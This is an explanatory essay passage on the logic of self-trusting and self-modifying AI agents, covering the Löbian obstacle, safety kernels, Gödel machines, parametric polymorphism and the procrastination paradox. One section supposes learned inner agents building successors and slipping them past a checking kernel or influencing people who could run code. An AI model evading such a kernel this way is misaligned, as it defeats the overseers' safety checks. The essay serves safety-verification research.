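A safety kernel has an easier task than the Gödel machine here. It doesn't have to show that a new checker is an improvement, only that it won't approve anything unsafe. If the old checker approves only safe actions, and the new one accepts only what the old logic can prove, then the new one approves only safe actions too. Milawa, a theorem prover that installs more powerful versions of its own checker, is a working example of this approach. (The definition of safety must still account for speed, because ten safe doses of a drug in a day may not be safe in an hour.)

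This method can produce faster checkers but can never add to what the AI can prove. Yudkowsky found it unsatisfying for that reason. He wanted an AI that could, for example, weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. With a fixed kernel, only people can make that kind of choice.

### Could a Gödel machine prove even one useful rewrite?

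Schmidhuber expected that some improvements would be easy to prove worthwhile. A machine might show that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher was worth the short time the change would take, without calculating the exact utility of either option. But Yudkowsky's electric shocks are a problem for this example. Suppose the present searcher would find and carry out some rewrite at step 1,000, and the faster one at step 500. Getting the rewrite sooner is an advantage only if the rewrite is good, and the machine knows in advance only that it will have proved the rewrite good. To conclude that an unknown future rewrite will actually be good, it has to trust its own proofs in general, which Löb's theorem prevents.

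Fallenstein and Soares identify this problem and a second one. A Gödel machine must prove that switching to new code is strictly better than not switching. If it doesn't switch, it can still rewrite itself later, so the proof needs an upper limit on how well the machine could do without switching now. But T can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't rule out that T is inconsistent. In that case, the unchanged machine could "prove" that any rewrite was useful, and by luck it might adopt the best program possible. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove any action strictly better than carrying on as it is.

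The lever example shows that this conclusion is too general. In that example, switching earned 990 points and not switching could earn at most 980. The 980-point limit follows from the reward axioms and the speed of the hardware, so even an inconsistent machine with perfect luck could not exceed it. The Gödel machine can therefore prove that this rewrite is useful.

A small change to the example brings the problem back. Suppose the axioms allow up to 2 points a step, although nothing actually earns more than 1. T then cannot prove that the unchanged machine won't find a program after 20 steps that earns 2 points in each of the remaining 980, for a total of 1,960. So the machine can no longer prove that earning 990 from the lever is better, even though no program could actually do better. It could consider a rewrite that presses the lever and also keeps searching, but then it would need to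 prove something about its new version's later rewrites, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the machine, which switches to new code if it can prove that the new code is at least as good as the old. This version could accept a rewrite that provably left all its behaviour unchanged. It doesn't help with the modified lever, because 990 is still less than 1,960.

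*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a self-improvement scheme conform to the Gödel machine by giving it read-only axioms and a read-only utility function, and proves that Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee carries over. But the guarantee covers only rewrites that the machine has already proved useful. It doesn't show that the machine can find such proofs, so this proposal doesn't settle the dispute either.

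So a Gödel machine can prove that some rewrites are useful, mainly when it has a low enough upper bound on what it could achieve without them. Improvements to its own search are much harder to justify, though Schmidhuber considered the ability to make them a major advantage of the design. He criticized earlier designs with fixed proof searchers because they could be slowed down by factors far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A fixed kernel avoids this disadvantage because it fixes only the checker. The searcher belongs to the learned part, so the AI can replace it without any proof. If the new searcher is worse, the AI loses some time and can go back to the old one.

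### Must an AI judge its successors like any other action?

The exact-copy rule breaks Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle because it lets the kernel start certain programs under a weaker standard than it applies to other actions. The reason for the principle is that an AI and its successors are part of the world the AI acts on. An AI could create a new agent by editing its own code, renting a server and loading a program, or paying an engineer to build a robot. These actions may have the same consequences, so it seems arbitrary to judge them by different standards.

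Fallenstein and Soares add that an AI may eventually want a completely different design. For example, it might spread itself over many computers, with no single program acting as the agent. A rule that refers to the agent and its successor might then have nothing to apply to. They want an AI to judge a radical redesign with the same tools it uses to judge leaving its code alone. In their model, even doing nothing counts as creating a successor, which is identical to the present agent.

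A designer whose main concern is safety can reject the principle. The exact-copy rule is easier to pass than the ordinary test, but only for programs the engineers have already proved safe in a stronger system. Everything else still needs a proof in T, and if the kernel can't find one, it does nothing. The double standard makes the AI less useful, as the battery example shows, but it doesn't allow anything dangerous. The principle is better understood as a requirement for a theory of how an agent could rationally redesign itself. Designers need such a theory if they want the AI to keep improving after they can no longer follow its reasoning, because they can't write special rules for designs they have never imagined.

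If another computer reads the two registers as instructions, though, writing a pair of numbers can start a program. The definition of Safe covers only what the registers hold, so the kernel could approve a pair with the right sum and product without anyone having considered what the other computer would do. The designers must either prevent other machines from reading the registers this way or include the effects of doing so in the definition of Safe.

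### A fixed learning algorithm

In late 2024 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of tiling agents, discussed online whether the obstacle still mattered. A commenter thought it was important for an AI that would improve itself all the way to superintelligence, but preferred to work on designs with a "fixed meta level", in which the learning algorithm stays the same while what it learns can become very powerful. The commenter suggested that this might make it easier to prove, or at least to argue informally, that the AI would end up with desirable properties. The commenter gave current deep learning as an example of a system that does not fully rewrite itself, even though its inner workings are unknown.

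Demski had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and used methods that looked less suspicious. He also preferred to prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties and that its successors will keep them, rather than prove every action safe.

But Demski didn't accept that a fixed learning algorithm would avoid the problem of self-improvement, and asked how anyone could be confident that such a system wasn't fully self-improving. If people don't know what algorithm the system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. Studying what the training process would produce in the long run wouldn't be enough either, since any interesting system would take too long to reach that point. The commenter replied that good enough guarantees about the whole system would imply that any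 badly aligned parts were too limited to start improving themselves. The commenter also doubted that people could learn within two decades to set up training that reliably gave an AI the intended goals.

Demski's objection is strong against relying on a fixed learning algorithm. Such an algorithm might be a single formula for adjusting the numbers in a neural network, which barely limits what the network learns to do. If the network can run code, it can write a new AI without altering the formula. A fixed kernel that checks proofs sits between the learned part and the world. An inner agent trying to build a successor would have to get it past the kernel, like any other suggester. The kernel would stop the agent only if the agent had no other way to run code or to influence people who could run it.

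## Can an agent trust successors that use the same logic?

The exact-copy rule doesn't cover an AI that designs a new kind of successor, and a line of successors built on T+n eventually ends. Between 2012 and 2015, researchers at MIRI or close to it found ways to continue the line indefinitely with every agent still acting only on proofs. One method requires the agents to believe something false, and another requires them to reason about a number whose value they can never learn.

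### A series of theories that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's upward-numbered series, in which each theory includes the soundness schema for the next, was inconsistent because the theories differed only in their numbering. Herreshoff's repair makes the numbers matter. Every proof has a code number, so call a number clean if it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, which is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. Tₙ is PA plus the following axiom for every statement φ, including statements about an arbitrary number:

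If n is clean and Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

An agent that reasons in T₀ can check that 0 is clean. It then has the soundness schema for T₁ and can approve a successor that reasons in T₁. The successor checks that 1 is clean and approves an agent that reasons in T₂, and so on.

The condition stops anyone from turning proofs in T₀ into proofs in T₁ by adding 1 to each index, even though every number passes the check if ZF is consistent. A general argument for this conversion would require every number to pass the check, and T₀ can't prove that.

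To see that T₀ is consistent, suppose it contained a proof of 0 = 1. ZF could check that proof line by line, so ZF would prove T₀ inconsistent. But ZF can also prove that if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent:

1. If ZF is inconsistent, some number m encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, so m is not clean.
2. Every axiom that Tₘ adds to PA begins "if m is clean", so these axioms are all trivially true, and Tₘ is sound.
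3. Since Tₘ is sound, the axioms of Tₘ₋₁ are true, so Tₘ₋₁ is sound as well. After m such steps, the argument reaches T₀.

Together, the two results would give a proof in ZF of ZF's own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The same argument applies to every other theory in the series.

These agents keep the ability to recognise good programs, which the agents using T+n lost. Each Tₙ includes PA+1, because it contains the soundness schema for the next theory, which includes PA. Since this is true of every Tₙ, the next theory also includes PA+1, so Tₙ includes PA+2, and so on. The millionth agent can still prove that the Goodstein routine always finishes.

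However, every agent in the series also concludes that ZF is inconsistent. Tₙ* denotes Tₙ plus the assumption that ZF is consistent, meaning that every number is clean.

1. Tₙ* proves that Tₙ₊₁* is consistent. If Tₙ₊₁* were inconsistent, Tₙ₊₁ would prove that ZF is inconsistent. Since n is clean, ZF would then be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.
2. PA can prove step 1 for all n at once, because the assumption makes a separate check of each number unnecessary.
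3. Let E be the statement that at least one of T₀*, T₁*, T₂* and so on is consistent. PA + E can then prove its own consistency. By E, some Tₖ* is consistent. It includes PA and, by step 1, it proves E. So a consistent theory proves everything that PA + E proves.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + E is inconsistent, which means that PA proves E false. Every Tₙ* is therefore inconsistent, and so every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

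An agent can check any particular number and find it clean, yet still believe that some number isn't. No contradiction follows, because there is no specific number that the agent believes is both clean and not clean.

Despite this false belief, if Tₙ proves that every number passes some mechanical check, then every number does pass. Otherwise PA could prove that a particular number fails, and Tₙ would be inconsistent. "The registers never hold 3 and 5" is a claim of this kind, with one check for each moment. But Tₙ can prove false claims that something will eventually happen. Suppose the suggester proposes a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and writes 2 and 6 in the registers when it finds one. Tₙ proves that this program will earn 20 points, but it will search forever and earn nothing.

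Fallenstein found a way to make the theories sound by restricting Herreshoff's axioms. As Fallenstein and Soares report, each theory then trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a program can check each case. Their example is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". The restricted axioms are true because the consistency argument still works and a consistent theory that includes PA can't prove a false statement of this form. The argument that ZF is inconsistent no longer works, because it applied the schema to "some number is not clean", which doesn't have this form.

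An agent in this restricted series can keep approving successors indefinitely and believes nothing false, but it can't rely on a successor's proof that a task will get done. If the series starts from PA, its agents also can't prove that the Goodstein routine always finishes, since this too is a claim that something eventually happens.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein had earlier tried to keep one theory for the whole line of successors. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a 2012 post, tests the idea on a game in which a player starts with a score of one and sees the source code of a program. The player can take its winnings or double its score by letting the program play on in its place, so it needs a way to tell whether a program that makes such decisions itself is safe. The first proof had an error, but Fallenstein soon posted a corrected system.

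The method is called parametric polymorphism, after a programming technique for writing one piece of code that works for many types of data. Here, one proof works for many values of a number. The theory Tκ is PA with an extra constant, κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms never identify. For every statement φ, Tκ has this axiom:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

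If φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom simply gives φ whenever κ > 0. This looks close to the premise of Löb's theorem, but Tκ can't prove that κ > 0. If it could, it would prove that a proof of 0 = 1 implies 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

For the registers, safety is defined by generations. Every program is safe for 0 generations. A program is safe for k + 1 generations if it never writes an unsafe pair itself and every successor it starts is safe for k generations. Each agent writes a pair only after proving in Tκ that the pair is safe, and starts a program only after proving in Tκ that the program is safe for κ generations.

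An agent A can now approve a successor B that follows the same two rules:

1. If κ = 0, B is safe for κ generations by definition.
2. If κ > 0, any pair that B writes has a proof of safety in Tκ. The axiom turns this into the statement that the pair is safe, because the statement doesn't mention κ.
3. If κ > 0, any program C that B starts has a proof in Tκ that C is safe for κ generations. By the axiom, C is safe for κ − 1 generations.
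4. B is therefore safe for κ generations.

This is a proof in Tκ, which B also uses. It refers to B's actions only in general terms, as the Vingean principle requires, and B can repeat the proof when considering C.

The argument would be worthless if Tκ proved false statements. Fallenstein showed by induction that its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. The case κ = 2 needs three rows:

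| Value of κ | What the extra axioms state | Why they are true | What a proof that B is "safe for κ generations" guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, since κ > 0 is false | There is nothing to check | Nothing |
| 1 | If Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with 0 in place of κ | The theorems of Tκ are true when κ is 0 | B writes only safe pairs |
| 2 | If Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with 1 in place of κ | The theorems of Tκ are true when κ is 1 | B and the successors it starts write only safe pairs |

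Suppose A starts B, B starts C, and C starts D. With κ = 2, A's proof covers B and C but not D. But the proof doesn't depend on the value of κ, so it also holds with κ = 3, which covers D, and with κ = 1,000,000. The engineers can conclude that every agent in the line is safe.

The finite chain is still present in a sense. Tκ proves what PA does when κ = 0, what PA+1 does when κ = 1, and what PA+2 does when κ = 2. But the axioms now stay the same from parent to child, and only the value assigned to κ decreases.

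The agent's belief that its line of successors is "safe for κ generations" is odd because κ doesn't measure anything in the world, so no observation could reveal its value. Anything the agent proves about κ must also be true when κ is 0, so it can't prove that the line will be safe for even one generation. Yet it starts B because of this belief. Its makers know that the line is safe for any number of generations, but the agent can't prove this itself because it would have to know that Tκ is sound.

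The agent also can't act on a report from another agent like itself. If a twin reports a proof that D is safe for κ generations, the agent can infer only that D is safe for κ − 1 generations, and only if κ > 0. But its own rule for starting D requires safety for κ generations. Losing one generation isn't a problem between parent and child, because the child's successor is one generation further from the parent. With the twin's report, the agent would start D itself, so there is no extra generation to make up for the loss.

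### The button that nobody presses

Even if an agent could trust successors in its own theory without any such restriction, it might never do anything. Yudkowsky described the problem in a 2013 technical report and called it the procrastination paradox. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares give, an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged. The agent reasons as follows:

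1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found a proof that it will get pressed even if I wait again.
3. If I press it, it gets pressed. If I have found such a proof, it also gets pressed, because what I prove is true.
4. So the button gets pressed either way, and I can wait.

At the next step the agent is in the same position and reaches the same conclusion, so it never presses the button. Every agent in the sequence has a proof that some agent will press it, and each proof depends on the one the next agent will find.

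Fallenstein and Soares turn this into a formal proof by extending set theory with an axiom that whatever the extended theory proves is true. They point out that the extended theory is inconsistent. Inconsistency alone doesn't explain the failure, though, because Herreshoff's series is consistent and fails in the same way. The agent in Tₙ knows that its successor will either press the button or prove in Tₙ₊₁ that it will get pressed. Because the agent can also prove that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, it concludes that the button will get pressed and waits. In effect, each agent leaves the job to one whose number encodes a contradiction in ZF. Such an agent would have no reason to trust its own successor, but none exists.

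An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory can't prove that its successor's proofs are true, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as set theory's way of solving the paradox. An agent needs enough trust in its own reasoning to accept a successor that is plainly safe, but not so much that it accepts a plan that plainly fails. Any method for getting around the obstacle must therefore also be tested on the button problem.

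Parametric polymorphism passes this check. Suppose an agent must prove that the button will get pressed within κ steps. Its theorems must also be true when κ is 0, so it can meet the goal only by pressing the button at once. This makes the agent too hasty when a task takes several steps. If it must first unlock the button, it can't prove that it will press it within κ steps. Designers could allow κ + 1 steps, but the agent would then need to prove directly that its successor will press the button in time, because the extra axioms don't help when κ is 0. The method works much better when the goal is to avoid something, since such goals are easy to meet for 0 steps.

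The restricted series also avoids the paradox, because its agents can't accept a successor's claim that the button will get pressed. An agent that prefers earlier results can avoid the paradox in any sound theory. If pressing the button is worth 1 point now, ½ at the next step and ¼ at the one after, waiting can earn at most ½, so the agent can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing.

Discounting also lets agents in the restricted series pursue rewards instead of only avoiding harm. Suppose each step can earn at most 1 point and counts half as much as the step before. All the steps after the first ten can then add at most 1/512 of a point. One action is therefore at least as good as another exactly when, for every pair of time limits, the first action's earnings up to one limit, plus the most that later steps could add, are at least the second's earnings up to the other limit. If the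 rewards are computable, each case is a finite calculation, and an agent can accept a claim of this form from its successor.

A reader commenting on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post that reproduces the paradox with agents that use probabilities, doubted that it could occur in reality. The fourth step of the agent's reasoning passes the task along without ever reaching an agent that does it. In a finite universe, the chain must end, and the last agent will have to press the button. The reader found it hard to take seriously a failure that needs infinite time.

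The reply was that a person sees at once that the button will get pressed only if somebody presses it, even with infinite time. A formal theory of good reasoning that omits this leaves out something people know how to do. Even with a finite deadline, say at step 1,000, the agents may all wait until the last moment, though each correctly believes that the button will get pressed. Discounting the future would stop them from waiting, but another participant asked whether a wonderful civilisation that died after any finite time could be almost as good as one that existed indefinitely. An agent that discounts the future must accept that, for some length of time, it would be.

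### A self-replacing program in a theorem prover

In *Vingean Reflection*, their 2015 survey of this research, Fallenstein and Soares explain why they kept working with logic even though they thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs. The usual theory of rational choice assumes that an agent can calculate the best action in every possible situation by working backwards from the last step. Such an agent has no use for a smarter successor, because it already knows everything the successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares objected to this theory because it assumes away the problem they wanted to study, not because the calculation would take too long. They considered proofs the best available model of reasoning that respects the Vingean principle.

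Later that year, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of parametric polymorphism in working software (*Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, 2015). HOL stands for higher-order logic, which allows statements about functions and properties as well as individual objects. HOL4 is a program that checks proofs in this logic. Kumar and collaborators had already defined inside HOL4 what it means for HOL to prove a statement (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). This gave them two copies of the logic, an outer HOL they worked in and an inner HOL they reasoned about.

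They had also proved that whatever the inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every way of interpreting its symbols that makes its axioms true. To derive "if φ is provable, then φ" from this, they needed one model in which the inner φ means the same as the outer φ. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds such a model for a given statement and proves that the two meanings agree. For example, given the expression for the number after x, it proves that the inner expression refers to the model's copy of that number. The software has about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script.

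By Gödel's second theorem, the outer HOL needs an assumption that the inner HOL lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Their software can then prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for almost any φ. When φ is false, this amounts to a proof that φ isn't provable.

This principle works only once, because the inner proofs can't use the assumption about the cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar show why one use might not be enough, using the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If the new version must keep the replacement mechanism unchanged, one use is enough, which is the same idea as the exact-copy rule. If a new version can change the mechanism, each version has to rely on proofs about the versions that follow it.

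They handle this with a method they call model polymorphism, in which a number t plays a part similar to κ. Let L(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any later versions it permits, leaves the file alone through t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof in HOL that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v). The software proves a new reflection principle:

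If HOL proves that L(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t, then L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t.

The engineers first check that the original version, v₀, behaves well until its first update. To show that v₀ is safe through t + 1 updates, they need every version it might install to be safe through t updates. The principle guarantees this if L(t + 1) holds. So L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀), which the replacement rule requires of a new version. A later version can therefore keep the same rule and meet this requirement by the same argument. Each update needs one more cardinal but leaves one fewer update to cover, so the two changes cancel.

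To conclude that the system is safe through any number of updates, people must accept L(t) for every t. This claim follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, an infinite number so large that the number of inaccessible cardinals below it equals the number itself. Set theorists use this assumption fairly often, but it is far stronger than anything most engineers rely on, and it seems excessive for an argument about a file.

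Fallenstein and Kumar also suggested using their method to build a version of HOL that can extend itself. Unlike Milawa, this version would require only a proof that whatever a new checker accepts is true, so the new checker could add to what the system can prove.

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked experts to assess the paper. In its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called the paper the first demonstration they knew of such reasoning to any depth in a general-purpose logic on a computer. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like it immediately. Fallenstein and Kumar had automated the logical argument for replacing an operating system, but they had not built the operating system, and nobody had used the method to verify an actual self-replacing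 program. HOL also seemed not to contain a runnable checker for its own proofs yet, which such a program would need.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with this assessment and reported that Kumar's follow-on project was going slowly because HOL needed more development. He wrote that the aim was to push people who work on program verification towards tools that could handle systems that change, and was never to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

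One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought there were easier ways around the obstacle. Designers could allow a large but finite number of generations, or build the AI from modules and let it improve some of them as long as those modules kept certain simple properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help, and that a finite chain avoids the obstacle without explaining how an agent could sensibly trust its own reasoning. That is a fair answer if the aim is to understand self-trust. But for a safety kernel, the modular suggestion is better than Soares allows, because the exact-copy rule is a design of that kind.

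### Trust in children but not in equals

All these constructions let a parent approve its successors without end. They do much less well on the four abilities that Weaver listed, which also concern an agent's trust in its equals and in its own unwritten proofs:

| Ability | Herreshoff's series | Parametric polymorphism | Model polymorphism in HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust: act on another reasoner's result | Yes, if the other reasoner uses a later theory in the series; no, if it uses the same one | No; the result comes with κ − 1 in place of κ | No; the result needs one more cardinal |
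| Reflective trust: act on knowing that a proof exists | Only if the proof is in a later theory | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Reflective coherence: go from "φ(n) is provable for every n" to "φ(n) for every n" | Only if the proofs are in a later theory | Only on the condition that κ > 0 | Only with one more cardinal |
| Disjunctive trust: treat "A, or A is provable" as A | Only if "provable" refers to a later theory | No; A may hold only with κ − 1 | No; A may need one more cardinal |

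The restricted version of Herreshoff's series scores the same as the original only for statements whose cases a program can check one by one.

Herreshoff's agents do best at accepting results from other agents, but only from their successors. This causes a problem when a parent hands its library of theorems to its child. The parent reasons in Tₙ, and the child, which reasons in Tₙ₊₁, can't prove that Tₙ is sound. If a theorem in the library depends on the soundness of Tₙ₊₁, the child may be unable to prove it at all.

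## Are there logics that can vouch for themselves?

The agents in these constructions all reason in systems that include PA, and they use "provable" in its usual sense. Löb's theorem depends on both assumptions. Its proof uses three facts about provability (P1, P2 and P3) and a sentence that refers to itself, so the theorem might not hold for a logic that lacks any one of these. Logicians have tried weakening arithmetic, replacing truth with a weaker condition, dropping an axiom about self-knowledge, and changing what counts as a proof of consistency.

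### Arithmetic without multiplication

From 1993 onwards, Dan Willard built systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency by taking it as an axiom. In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard 2020), the axiom states roughly that there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with the axiom itself. The diagonal lemma, which supplies the sentence L in Löb's proof, also supplies this axiom.

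If we add to PA an axiom stating that the resulting system is consistent, that system is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Willard found arithmetics weak enough to remain consistent when such an axiom is added.

These arithmetics can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product, but they can check any particular product using division. For example, they can express 2 × 6 = 12 by saying that 12 ÷ 2 is 6 and that 11 ÷ 2, rounded down, is less than 6.

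This matters because proofs are encoded as numbers. Writing one number after another gives a result about as large as their product. For example, writing 4567 after 123 gives 1,234,567, while 123 × 4567 is 561,741. A system that can't guarantee that any two numbers have a product therefore can't guarantee that any two proofs can be joined into one, and P2 depends on joining proofs.

Weakening multiplication alone is not enough. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák, showed that a natural system using ordinary proofs can't prove its own consistency if it can prove that every number has a next number. Designers of systems that prove their own consistency must either do without a proof of this too or restrict the method of proof. One restricted method, the semantic tableau, proves a statement by assuming it is false and showing that every resulting case contains a contradiction. It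 can prove the same theorems as ordinary methods, but its proofs can be much longer because it has no rule for inferring B from A and "if A, then B".

| Method of proof | What the system proves always exists | Can it prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proofs | Not even the next number | Some systems can |
| Ordinary proofs | The next number | No natural system can |
| Tableaux | Sums, but not products | Some systems can |
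| Tableaux | Sums and products | Most systems can't |
| Tableaux, with every "A or not A" as an axiom | Sums, but not products | No |

Willard proved the result in the last row in 2020. The added axioms give no new theorems, but they shorten proofs, which is enough to make Gödel's theorem apply again.

A kernel could do a lot in one of these systems. For every consistent extension of PA, Willard constructed a self-verifying system that proves versions of all the extension's theorems of the form "for every n, ψ(n)", where a program can check each case. The claim "the registers never hold an unsafe pair" has this form. If the registers are 64-bit, the kernel can also calculate every product it needs.

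Willard (2018) argued in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* that practical problems such as global warming don't require short proofs that gigantic numbers exist. His example is 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which has about 10³⁰ binary digits. Starting from 2, it takes 100 squarings to reach this number, but about 10³⁰ doublings. However, the kernel would have to reject a program whose safety proof assumes that a routine for multiplying numbers of any size always returns an answer.

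Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found no way to adapt these systems to a line of successors. One difficulty is that the parent still needs the step from □Safe(a) to Safe(a). In the register example, with ordinary arithmetic, this step would follow from consistency, because any proof that writing 3 and 5 is safe could be joined to the calculation that 3 × 5 is 15 to give a contradiction. But a system of Willard's kind can't in general guarantee that the joined proof exists.

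The "I am consistent" axiom also gives the kernel no new evidence that it is consistent. People believe the axiom because they have proved the weak system consistent using stronger arithmetic.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver keeps the whole of PA and weakens what an agent concludes about its own theorems. Instead of concluding that they are true, it concludes that they are assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting them. Write Assert(φ) for "φ is assertible". The main axioms are:

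- If φ, then Assert(φ).
- If φ and "if φ, then ψ" are both assertible, so is ψ.
- If φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all assertible, so is "φ(n) for every n".
- Each of the system's main axioms is assertible.

Weaver leaves out the step from Assert(φ) to φ because accepting it would mean accepting all proofs at once, including any that used the step itself. He also doesn't assume "A or not A" when A mentions assertibility, though the principle still holds in ordinary arithmetic.

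The sentence "This sentence is not assertible" shows why the second restriction is needed. If it were true, the first axiom would make it assertible, which is a contradiction, so it is false. Ordinary logic would then conclude that the sentence is assertible. Its negation is assertible too, because the system has just proved it, so the system would have to accept a contradiction as assertible. Without "A or not A", the system can't get from the sentence being false to its being assertible.

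Weaver's first theorem is that such a system proves that everything it can prove is assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. The first holds because the axioms are assertible and any inference from assertible statements yields another assertible statement. The second holds because T can prove, for every n, that "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and so is the general statement that no number encodes such a proof. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the system can derive only Assert(φ) from □φ, not φ itself.

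This endorsement is weak because the axioms never imply that any statement is *not* assertible, and they would all hold even if every statement were assertible, including 0 = 1. The real assurance comes from a second theorem, proved outside the system. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, then for any false arithmetical statement φ, the system proves none of φ, Assert(φ), Assert(Assert(φ)), and so on. Designers can therefore let an agent act on Assert(φ) whenever it could act on φ, which Weaver calls the box rule.

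Consistency would not be enough. If the designers started from PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the resulting system would be consistent, but it would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, so under the box rule the agent could write 3 and 5.

With the box rule, the agent has all four abilities on Weaver's list. If an assistant reports a proof of Safe(a), the agent can conclude Assert(Safe(a)) and act without fetching the proof. If the agent proves that every φ(n) is provable, it can conclude that "φ(n) for every n" is assertible. And if it proves "A, or A is provable", then A is assertible in either case.

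Successors that act on their own are a harder case. In Weaver's simpler option, the second agent can think but not act, so it is an assistant whose results the first agent can already use.

The other option lets each agent act. Weaver adds an endless sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first agent acts only on a proof that its action will achieve the goal, with κ₁ layers of Assert in front of the goal. Its successor's test has κ₂ layers. When the successor acts, the first agent knows that the successor has a proof, which adds one layer, for a total of κ₂ + 1 = κ₁. So the successor passes the first agent's test, and every agent can use the same system.

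No ordinary numbers satisfy all these axioms, because a sequence of natural numbers can't go down forever. Any finite selection of them can be satisfied, so the axioms are consistent. Weaver assumed that versions of both his theorems would hold for the enlarged system, but they can't both hold:

1. For every n, the system can prove that κ₁ is at least n, because κ₁ = κₙ₊₁ + n. It can also prove that it has all these proofs.
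2. By the first theorem, "κ₁ is at least n" is assertible for every n.
3. By the axiom about general statements, "κ₁ is at least as large as every number" is assertible.
4. That would make κ₁ at least as large as κ₁ + 1, so 0 = 1 is assertible, contrary to the second theorem.

Every statement can then be asserted, with any number of layers, and the agents may do anything, including writing 3 and 5. Parametric polymorphism avoids this problem because its single κ can be an ordinary number.

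### Knowledge without introspection

Ahrenbach tries to repair the logics of knowledge and belief by removing P3. For knowledge, P3 becomes positive introspection, which means that an agent that knows φ also knows that it knows φ. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, takes this as an axiom. The more common S5 implies it, because in S5 whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't (negative introspection). The standard logic of belief, KD45, has positive introspection for beliefs, and a logic by Kraus and Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief implies it for both. All four become inconsistent if the agent can form sentences like L.

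Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. Both also omit negative introspection, which would bring positive introspection back. In the first logic, an agent that believes φ must not *believe* that it doesn't know φ. The second requires only the weaker condition that the agent not *know* that it doesn't know φ.

Löb's proof no longer works in either logic, but a simpler paradox does. Both logics still assume that whatever the agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. Let N be the sentence "The agent does not know N":

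1. If the agent knew N, then N would be true, so the agent would not know N. Therefore the agent does not know N.
2. This is what N states, so N is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows N, which contradicts line 1.

If, as Ahrenbach insists, human-like agents can form self-referential sentences, neither logic can describe their knowledge consistently. The paradox doesn't arise in a logic of belief alone, because beliefs can be false. But for the same reason, a kernel can't conclude that an action is safe just because its successor believes it is.

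### Consistency one proof at a time

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that PA can prove its own consistency, and that this removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying AI. He accepts Gödel's second theorem but denies that the statement it shows to be unprovable is the right way to express consistency.

That statement is "for every x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov replaces it with a scheme, an endless series of separate statements: 0 is not such a code, 1 is not such a code, and so on. A selector proof of such a series consists of a procedure that writes a proof of each statement and a single proof that the procedure always works. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, traces the idea to the mathematician David Hilbert.

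Given the code of a proof d in PA, Artemov's procedure works as follows:

1. Find the most complex formula in d, measured by its nesting of "for every" and "there is".
2. Choose a definition of truth that covers formulas up to that complexity. PA can't define truth for all its statements at once, but it can do so up to any fixed level.
3. Show that the axioms used in d are true by this definition and that each inference preserves truth, so every line of d is true.
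4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, d does not prove it.

PA can verify that this procedure works for every d. But more complex proofs need new definitions of truth, and PA can't combine the results into the single general statement.

Artemov considers the general statement too strong. The axioms of PA also hold in structures that contain infinite numbers in addition to 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, an infinite number satisfies the formula for "code of a proof of 0 = 1", but it doesn't correspond to an actual proof, because proofs are finite. The separate statements cover only ordinary numbers.

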